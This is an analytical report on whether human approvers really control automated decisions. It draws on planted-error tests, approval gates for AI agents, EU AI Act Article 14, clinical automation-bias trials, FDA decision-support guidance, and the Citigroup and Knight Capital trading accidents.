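A low override rate can't prove that an approver is negligent or in control. Two doctors might each reverse six of 300 recommended denials, a rate of 2 per cent. If the first doctor's system made six mistakes and the second's made 60, the first doctor could have caught every error while the second missed nine out of ten. If 50 errors were planted among the recommendations, the first doctor would probably catch nearly all of them and the second about five.

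Combining an approver's correct reversals with the share of planted errors they catch gives an estimate of how many real errors they missed. If a doctor correctly reverses six denials and catches 30 per cent of planted errors, the batch probably contained about 20 real errors, of which about 14 got through. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

A high override rate doesn't prove that approvers are in control either. Green (2021) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the system too often. But people often make decisions worse by overriding the system. In several US jurisdictions, judges have frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which has increased detention.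 If a firm set its approvers a target for overrides, they could meet it by reversing good recommendations.

### Layers of oversight and requests from AI agents

A doctor who catches only 30 per cent of planted errors because the caseload is too heavy usually can't fix the problem. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. *Real-time* oversight changes single outputs, such as when a doctor stops a denial. *Systemic* oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system, the task or the organisation. *Compliance* oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. At the insurer, an analyst might notice that denials of heart scans had doubled since the last update and ask the supplier to retrain the model. A compliance officer who saw the same pattern in patients' complaints could order the insurer to have the model retrained.

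The layers depend on one another for information. A doctor who refuses ten similar denials in a morning has learned something about the system, but the analyst won't know unless the doctor can report it. Adding people can also create gaps. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers.

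Real-time oversight is especially hard with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as writing and running code. An approval gate requires an agent to get its user's permission before it runs a command or sends a message. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 15 seconds to read, the user spends 50 minutes a day reading them, much of it on requests that are obviously harmless.

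The user has plenty of causal power here, but may know too little to use it well. The user may see a command without seeing what it will do, and two requests that look harmless separately may be dangerous together, such as opening a file of passwords and connecting to an outside server. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, which might need advance control through guardrails set before deployment. If the user let the agent edit files in one folder without asking and blocked its network access, the 200 daily requests might fall to 20, and the same 50 minutes would allow two and a half minutes for each.

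Even people whose whole job is to check AI output may look for shortcuts when there is a lot of it. McClune's opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Like approvers, they were making judgements in bulk, though they were not approving an agent's requests.

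### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal requirements. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software for sorting job applications and scoring credit as examples. Suppliers, which the Act calls providers, must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

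Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deploying firm to carry out, or do both. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the deploying firm to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Under Article 14, the companies must equip the overseer for the job. The article lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues compare these abilities with their own conditions.

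| What the overseer must be able to do | Related condition |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor how it is working | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret the system's output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
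| Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt | Causal power and self-control |

The list includes little that corresponds directly to intentions. It also omits understanding the system's input, which Sterz and colleagues think can matter as much as understanding the output. A doctor could interpret a recommendation correctly and still miss that the system had never received the patient's latest test result.

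The article also sets no minimum level of performance. If an insurer subject to Article 14 found that its doctors caught 30 per cent of planted errors, it could not tell from the text whether that was good enough. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, but most are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

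The delay is one reason why Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, changed the starting dates for both Article 14 and Article 26:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, listed in Annex I

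The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private firm could therefore keep using an older system for years without having to meet Article 14. However, suppliers and deploying firms must comply by 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, even if the design does not change.

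### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all three approaches rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms.

Most of the evidence Green reviews suggests that people can't reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong. Automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check. Explanations of a system's output can increase people's trust in incorrect recommendations. Part of the difficulty is that organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

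Second, Green argues that ineffective oversight does harm, because it makes a poor system look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use the scores unless they are allowed to change sentences, and in that case the court needed to ask whether they were good enough.

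Oversight can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and said the technology had not failed. The chief had also admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the detectives could have done better, but holds the chief and the companies that sold the technology more responsible because they chose to put it into use.

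Green would require public agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. Green thinks officials should improve or stop using an algorithm they would trust only with frequent human corrections.

Sterz and colleagues reply that we shouldn't dismiss oversight before working out what makes it effective, but they are equally wary of laws that require it without defining it. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green also accepts that better design may help, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation. The evidence is therefore a reason not to assume that oversight works, but a particular arrangement still might. A planted-error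 test is one way to provide the proof that Green wants from agencies, and a firm that refused to run one would have little basis for telling regulators that its approvers protect anyone.

### The case for keeping a human signature

Even an approver who misses most ordinary errors may be worth having, partly because they can support *contestability*, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it and have it reconsidered. A doctor who has to record a reason for each denial helps the patient much more than one who only signs, because the patient then has something specific to dispute. When Nick van Terheyden appealed against Cigna's refusal to pay for a blood test, an outside reviewer corrected the mistake months after a doctor had signed the denial. An insurer could offer such a review without requiring a signature on the original denial.

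A signature also gives patients, their doctors and regulators a named person to ask. That person can explain the decision or admit that they never saw the file, which is useful to an investigator. But naming someone who lacks the time or information to refuse would recreate the problem Green describes in Detroit.

The strongest reason to have a person check even a few recommendations is that it protects against rare but gross failures. Suppose a faulty update makes half of the insurer's 300 recommended denials wrong. A doctor who properly reads ten files chosen at random has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one error, and will probably find about five. If only six of the 300 are wrong, the doctor has less than a one in five chance of finding any. So a doctor who reads very little can still notice that the system has broken down, but can do almost nothing for the few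 patients whom a working system wrongly refuses.

An auditor could read ten files just as well without signing the other 290. Requiring a doctor's approval has an advantage over an audit only if the doctor reads the sample before the letters go out and can hold the whole batch. An insurer that keeps the signature for this purpose should therefore give the doctor time to read the sample and the authority to stop all 300 denials when something looks badly wrong.

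## Evidence from clinical decision support

*Clinical decision support* is software that gives doctors warnings or recommendations about individual patients. The doctors who use it can usually see the patient and the full record, and nobody questions their right to reject its advice. Researchers have also run experiments much like the planted-error test. Medicine is therefore a good place to find out whether people who formally make a decision control it. The evidence points to two opposite failures. Doctors dismiss most drug-safety alerts, and they often follow diagnostic recommendations that are wrong.

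### Drug alerts that prescribers dismiss

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent. The share of overrides that expert reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent, so a high override rate may reflect good judgement or carelessness.

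*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 warnings about drug combinations, issued between 2009 and 2011 in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Although the practices had screened the alerts to keep unimportant ones to a minimum, prescribers accepted only 40 per cent. The researchers checked eight random overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and considered 338 of the 496 appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure, damage to the heart and other harms. The share of appropriate overrides may be higher among prescribers who override less often.

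These prescribers can refuse alerts, and they do. But a prescriber who clicks past every alert will also click past the one that matters. Refusing by habit is then as unresponsive to reasons as automatic approval, because the treatment no longer depends on the warning's content.

Poor alerts encourage the habit. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts doctors to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a later test on 38,455 hospital stays. Only 12 per cent of the alerts were right, and the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. If checking an alert took five minutes, a doctor would spend about 42 minutes for each real case found. The hospital can work out how many alerts are false by comparing them with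 what happened to the patients, which is hard for doctors who see one alert at a time. Only the hospital or the supplier can change the model.

### Wrong recommendations that doctors follow

In the best-known experiment on the opposite failure, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

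| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares good advice with bad advice, so part of the gap comes from good advice helping. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises, also included a baseline. Correct recommendations improved their decisions, and wrong ones made them significantly less accurate than at baseline. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also put no patients at risk, and its advice contained far more errors than systems in clinical use make. It shows that even very experienced radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a real clinic.

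An AI system can also mislead by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the prompts to 39 per cent with them. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result is relevant to any arrangement like the invented insurer's, where the approver attends only to the cases that the system picks out.

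Language models give doctors a diagnosis along with fluent reasons for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could use ordinary reference sources and consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the model's real recommendations, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

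Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the errors did not affect scores on the three cases without them, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The doctors could ignore the model, but about 70 per cent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. GPT-4o is an old model, but this hardly affects the result, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped, only that doctors who took it could still be misled.

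Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from what they thought was either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more general difficulty in judging advice.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An approver who has already reached a view can compare it with the recommendation. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this arrangement with 46 doctors from 21 countries who treat skin conditions. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the doctor saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the guideline or textbook passages it cited. The doctor rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or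 changed their own.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the doctors kept the right answer in 31 of them (65 per cent). This looks much better than the mammography result, but the tasks were too different to conclude that judging first was the reason. All the doctors answered first, and some may have improved simply by thinking again.

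*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that varied when doctors consulted an AI. Seventy US doctors worked on complex written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some could use it from the start. Others worked alone with conventional resources, then gave the model their answers and received a second opinion. The first group scored 85 per cent. The second scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's answers and 82 per cent afterwards. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant overall, though doctors who used the AI from the start did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

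Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which order better protects doctors from bad advice. The researchers told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. A hospital that wants two independent judgements should therefore withhold the doctor's answer from the model as well as the model's answer from the doctor.

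### Experience, explanations and time pressure

Experience usually helps people resist false AI findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI and once without. When the AI's finding was false, the inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only seven with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The study had too few readers to establish that experts are immune, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment clearly weren't.

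The effect of explanations is less encouraging. Chanda and colleagues grouped the doctors' decisions by whether the doctor thought at least one of CORA's citations supported its answer.

| | Doctor saw a supporting citation | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

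When citations seemed supportive, doctors made better use of good advice but resisted bad advice much less. The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Doctors also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have read the passages more generously. Still, Chanda and colleagues' explanation is plausible. A passage can concern the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct, and a busy reader may not notice the difference.

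Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking explains much of the pattern. A radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it again, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a boss checks less when learning takes more effort, but none of the trials in Sánchez's review tested it.

Time pressure should make automation bias worse for the same reason. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, states that the bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user can't adequately consider other information. This inference is reasonable, but none of the experiments described here tested it by giving some doctors less time than others. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and still followed bad advice, so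 generous time limits alone are not enough to prevent automation bias.

### How often the system is wrong

Most experiments include far more AI errors than a good system makes, which makes the harm easier to measure but exaggerates how often it occurs. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without a model's help. The model's error rate was low, at 2.3 per cent (120 of 5,264 assisted readings).

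The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the model's wrong answer in 93 of those 120 readings, but their unaided diagnosis had already been wrong in 81 of the 93. They changed a right diagnosis to the model's wrong one in only 12, so the 93 matches overstate automation bias. Across the whole trial, pathologists using the model corrected 477 wrong diagnoses and changed 32 right ones to wrong ones.

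The lung trial had few losses mainly because the model was rarely wrong, so the low number doesn't show that the pathologists were good at resisting its errors. They reached a correct final diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings, so at most 39 of their unaided diagnoses were correct. They gave up at least 12 of these, or three in ten. The doctors in Chanda's study gave up a similar share, 17 of 48.

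By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, a lower error rate should also reduce checking. No study here varied the error rate alone, so the size of this effect in medicine is unknown.

### When following the system is the better choice

Doctors also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Sánchez reports that those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial didn't establish why the doctors failed to benefit, but Goh, Gallo and colleagues suggest that some dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression.

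The figures that Chanda and colleagues report make it possible to work out what would have happened if their doctors had used CORA differently.

| What the doctors do | Right answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Use CORA as they did in the study | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always adopt CORA's answer | 644 | 87.5% |
| Adopt CORA's answer only when it is right and theirs is wrong | 692 | 94.0% |

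When only one of the two was right, it was CORA 78 per cent of the time. A doctor with no special reason to doubt its answer would therefore have done better to follow it. The last row shows how much doctors could gain by judging perfectly when to follow CORA, but they were far from doing so.

Gaube and colleagues call it *synergy* when a person and an AI system together outperform either one alone, and treat it as the most demanding standard of effective oversight. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields, found that on average people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. Newer medical evidence partly supports these findings.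 *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with language models outperformed clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, though the results varied widely and many of the studies had a risk of bias.

The evidence from real patients is stronger for image-reading systems. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm.

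Given results like these, a doctor who defers to an AI system does not necessarily lose control. Doctors rely on laboratory results without repeating the tests because they have good grounds for trusting the laboratory, and they would stop if those grounds disappeared. They can rely on an AI system in the same way. A doctor who chooses when to rely on the system has a form of advance control, but needs some way of finding out if the system gets worse. If the hospital makes that choice and its doctors merely comply, the hospital has most of the control.

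Deference of this kind depends on evidence about the system, not on a convincing case for one answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reread mammograms after seeing an AI's assessment. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Trainees can check whether the AI is right in a particular case by looking at the image again. If they only become more confident because they trust the AI, they learn nothing new about the image, though their trust may be justified if the AI has a good record.

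### Skills that fade with use

Reliance on AI can also change what doctors are able to do without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. Sánchez reviews a trial of 685 patients in which software that marks suspicious areas raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without the software after it came into routine use. They compared 1,443 unaided colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. The proportion of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

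The study was observational, not randomised, so the patients, the season or the organisation of the clinics may have differed between the periods with and without the software. The detection rate was still lower after the researchers adjusted for several factors, but they could not adjust for differences they did not measure. Three months is also too short to tell whether a loss would last. Even if using the software caused the fall, the doctors may have been less attentive when it was off, rather than less skilled. The study is an early warning, and Sánchez's search found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

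If skills do fade, an approver can lose control without any change to their formal powers. A doctor can only catch the software's mistakes by noticing something it missed, which takes the skill that the software has made less necessary. In Douer and Meyer's model, a rational approver whose ability declines should defer to the software more. Deferring more gives them less practice, which may reduce their ability further. The hospital loses some control too. It can still switch off a faulty system, but if its doctors have come to depend on the software, doing so may leave patients worse off than they were before it was introduced.

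The loss of skill would be hard to notice while the software worked well, because total detection could rise even as unaided detection fell. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that institutions should require structured practice without AI, as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. The article offers little direct evidence that such practice preserves skill in medicine, but regular sessions would at least let a hospital measure its doctors' unaided ability before it needed to rely on it.

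### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, whether a clinician can check a recommendation helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software that produced it. A medical device may need the FDA's clearance or approval before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains the four criteria that the software must meet:

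1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or certain signals and patterns, such as heart traces.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it to diagnose or treat a patient.

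The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, suppliers state what the software is for and what information it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they developed it, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show relevant facts and anything missing or unexpected in the data.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. For example, a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from ordinary medical information may fall outside device regulation, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours does not. A sepsis alarm also remains a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in their presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that the FDA used to consider urgency under the third criterion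 as well.

The guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. Such software fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

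Systems that analyze mammograms, brain scans or colonoscopy images fail the first criterion and remain devices, even if a doctor can easily check their output. The fourth criterion therefore matters most for software that works with text, so the experiments with language models are the most relevant evidence.

These studies give reason to doubt that letting doctors review a recommendation is enough. The doctors in Pakistan had reference sources, time and training in how to evaluate a model's output, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. CORA showed its users the passages behind each answer, much as the FDA recommends, but doctors who started with the right answer usually gave it up when they thought a passage supported a wrong one. A supplier could therefore meet the criterion with software whose errors doctors rarely catch. The guidance says developers may sometimes need to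 test usability, but it doesn't require them to show that clinicians reject wrong recommendations.

A supplier also cannot control how much time doctors have. The FDA asks whether the decision is time-critical, but a hospital can rush doctors through decisions that aren't urgent by booking more patients, just as an insurer can rush its reviewers by increasing their caseloads. Doctors using the same software might therefore review its recommendations properly in one hospital and only nominally in another.

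The recommendation to publish performance results is more promising. If doctors knew that only 12 per cent of a system's alerts were right, they would have good reason to treat it differently from one that was right 98 per cent of the time. They can't learn how often a system is right by examining the basis of a single recommendation. But published figures can also justify relying on the software, which is in tension with the criterion that doctors should not rely primarily on it. When a system is more accurate than its users, patients may be safer if doctors usually follow it and somebody else checks it. The exemption removes one such check, the FDA's review before sale.

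A better test would measure what clinicians do when the software is wrong. Chanda and colleagues recommend that evaluations report results separately for cases in which the clinician and the system disagree, especially those in which the system is wrong. A supplier could run a trial with planted errors and publish the share that clinicians caught. Trials would cost more than a label, so the FDA might require them only for software whose errors could cause serious harm.

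The FDA has not yet decided how to treat generative AI, including language models. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy, and invited comments until 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the approach under discussion would assess risk by how strongly the software directs its user and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA's paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices.

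*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. Groups representing health care providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. The providers have an obvious interest in shifting responsibility to the makers, but the trials support part of their case because a doctor who sees one recommendation at a time cannot easily discover how often a system is wrong.

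## Evidence from algorithmic trading

In *algorithmic trading*, a computer program decides details such as whether to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity. It may send the order within a few millionths of a second. According to *In the Matter of Latour Trading LLC* (2015), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the trading firm sent an average of 233 million orders a month between October 2010 and April 2015. If each approval took one second, Latour would have needed about 400 full-time staff to approve every order, and many of the prices would have changed before anyone had read the orders.

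Trading firms therefore exercise control at other points, mostly in advance. They set limits before a program runs, and automatic *pre-trade checks* compare each order with those limits before it leaves the firm. Staff also monitor the trading and can stop it.

Accidents provide the most detailed evidence of how well these controls work, because regulators publish investigations of firms whose controls failed. The evidence is therefore a poor guide to how often the controls succeed. The programs in the three cases below also followed fixed rules and were much simpler than current AI systems.

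### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. Each unit of the share index was worth more than $7,600, so the software created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

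Two British regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million and published their findings, which it did not dispute. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) comes from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) comes from the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. They describe three points at which the trader could have noticed the mistake before any order reached an exchange:

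1. The trader checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. A data feed had failed, so the software multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of the index price and displayed −58,000,000. This looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total.
2. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the *soft blocks*, which are limits a trader may ignore. The trader overrode them without reading the whole list.
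3. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

The trader would have had to go through 40 screens to read every warning. The most important warning, about the value of the whole basket, was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because the software lacked the market data to calculate one. Missing data therefore undermined both the trader's own check and the warning that should have backed it up.

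The firm also had *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override. The FCA's figures, which are rounded, show what happened to the 349 orders.

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248bn |
| The algorithmic trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7bn |
| They began to sell, then automatic controls suspended them | 242 | $163bn |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |

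The algorithm divided the accepted orders into small pieces to sell over the day, which kept most of the basket off the market. Even so, it sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. In the first five minutes, an index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent below its previous close. The firm lost $48 million.

The staff responsible for monitoring did not stop the sale. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it mainly served outside clients. The covering team was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The trader discovered the error while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly, and cancelled the orders at 09:10. The other monitoring team sent its first email about the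 problem 20 minutes later.

### The trader, the firm's design and the hard blocks

The trader made the original mistake and approved the basket, so the trader scores 1 on the pivotality measure. But other people at Citigroup could also have prevented the accident. The firm's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. Nobody had introduced the block in London. The FCA found that such a block would have cancelled every order.

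The firm's design also made its warnings easy to ignore. The trader had the formal power to cancel everything, but the useful information was hard to find among hundreds of other messages on the screen. Linklaters, a law firm, suggests that the screen may have accustomed traders to overriding warnings without reading them. This is an inference, but it fits evidence that doctors often dismiss drug alerts.

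The hard blocks stopped 56 per cent of the basket's value without requiring anyone's attention, even though the limit for each order was $2 billion, far more than the trader meant to sell in total. The firm later cut the limit to $250 million. Another control suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 per cent at the start of the Covid pandemic, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident.

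The FCA counts 58 blocked orders, while the Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 hard blocks among the 711 alerts. The most likely explanation is that the first figure is for orders and the second is for warnings. One hard block applied to orders above $2 billion and another to orders above 200 million shares, so an order that exceeded both limits could have produced two warnings. Seven such orders would account for the difference, though neither regulator explains it.

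The seven orders that the trading system did not accept should not be added to the 58, even though that also makes 65. The system rejected those seven later, because of missing data and markets that were closed for the holiday, so it was partly luck that they were blocked. They account for the extra $7 billion in a summary by the FCA (2024), which gives the amount blocked by controls as $255 billion rather than $248 billion.

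A hard block gives a firm control only if the people it restrains cannot change it. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the business changed a limit on order size 985 times without the required approval.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

At Knight Capital, a US broker, people tried to stop a software failure, whereas at Citigroup software had caught part of a person's mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that in July 2012 a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges. The eighth kept an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some new customer orders activated it on 1 August. The function used to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had since moved the code that counted the shares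 filled and had never retested the function.

From about 8:01 that morning, a system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified an error in the order router. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of this kind. After the market opened at 9:30, the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to a summary by the SEC (2013). The SEC's full order instead refers to millions of orders and over 4 million completed trades. Knight lost more than $460 million.

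Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened. But their monitoring tool did not display the limits or issue automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. They could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the staff had causal power, because they could have disconnected the system, but lacked epistemic access, because they did not understand the fault. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system.

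The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order, so it gave the firm only nominal control. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. If these positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in the first second, and a person who disconnected the router after five minutes would have stopped them at about $740 million.

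Human approval could still have helped at an earlier stage. The SEC concluded that if a second technician had checked the installation, Knight could have found the missed server and prevented the accident. That single check would have covered millions of orders, and the technician would have had more than a fraction of a second to do it.

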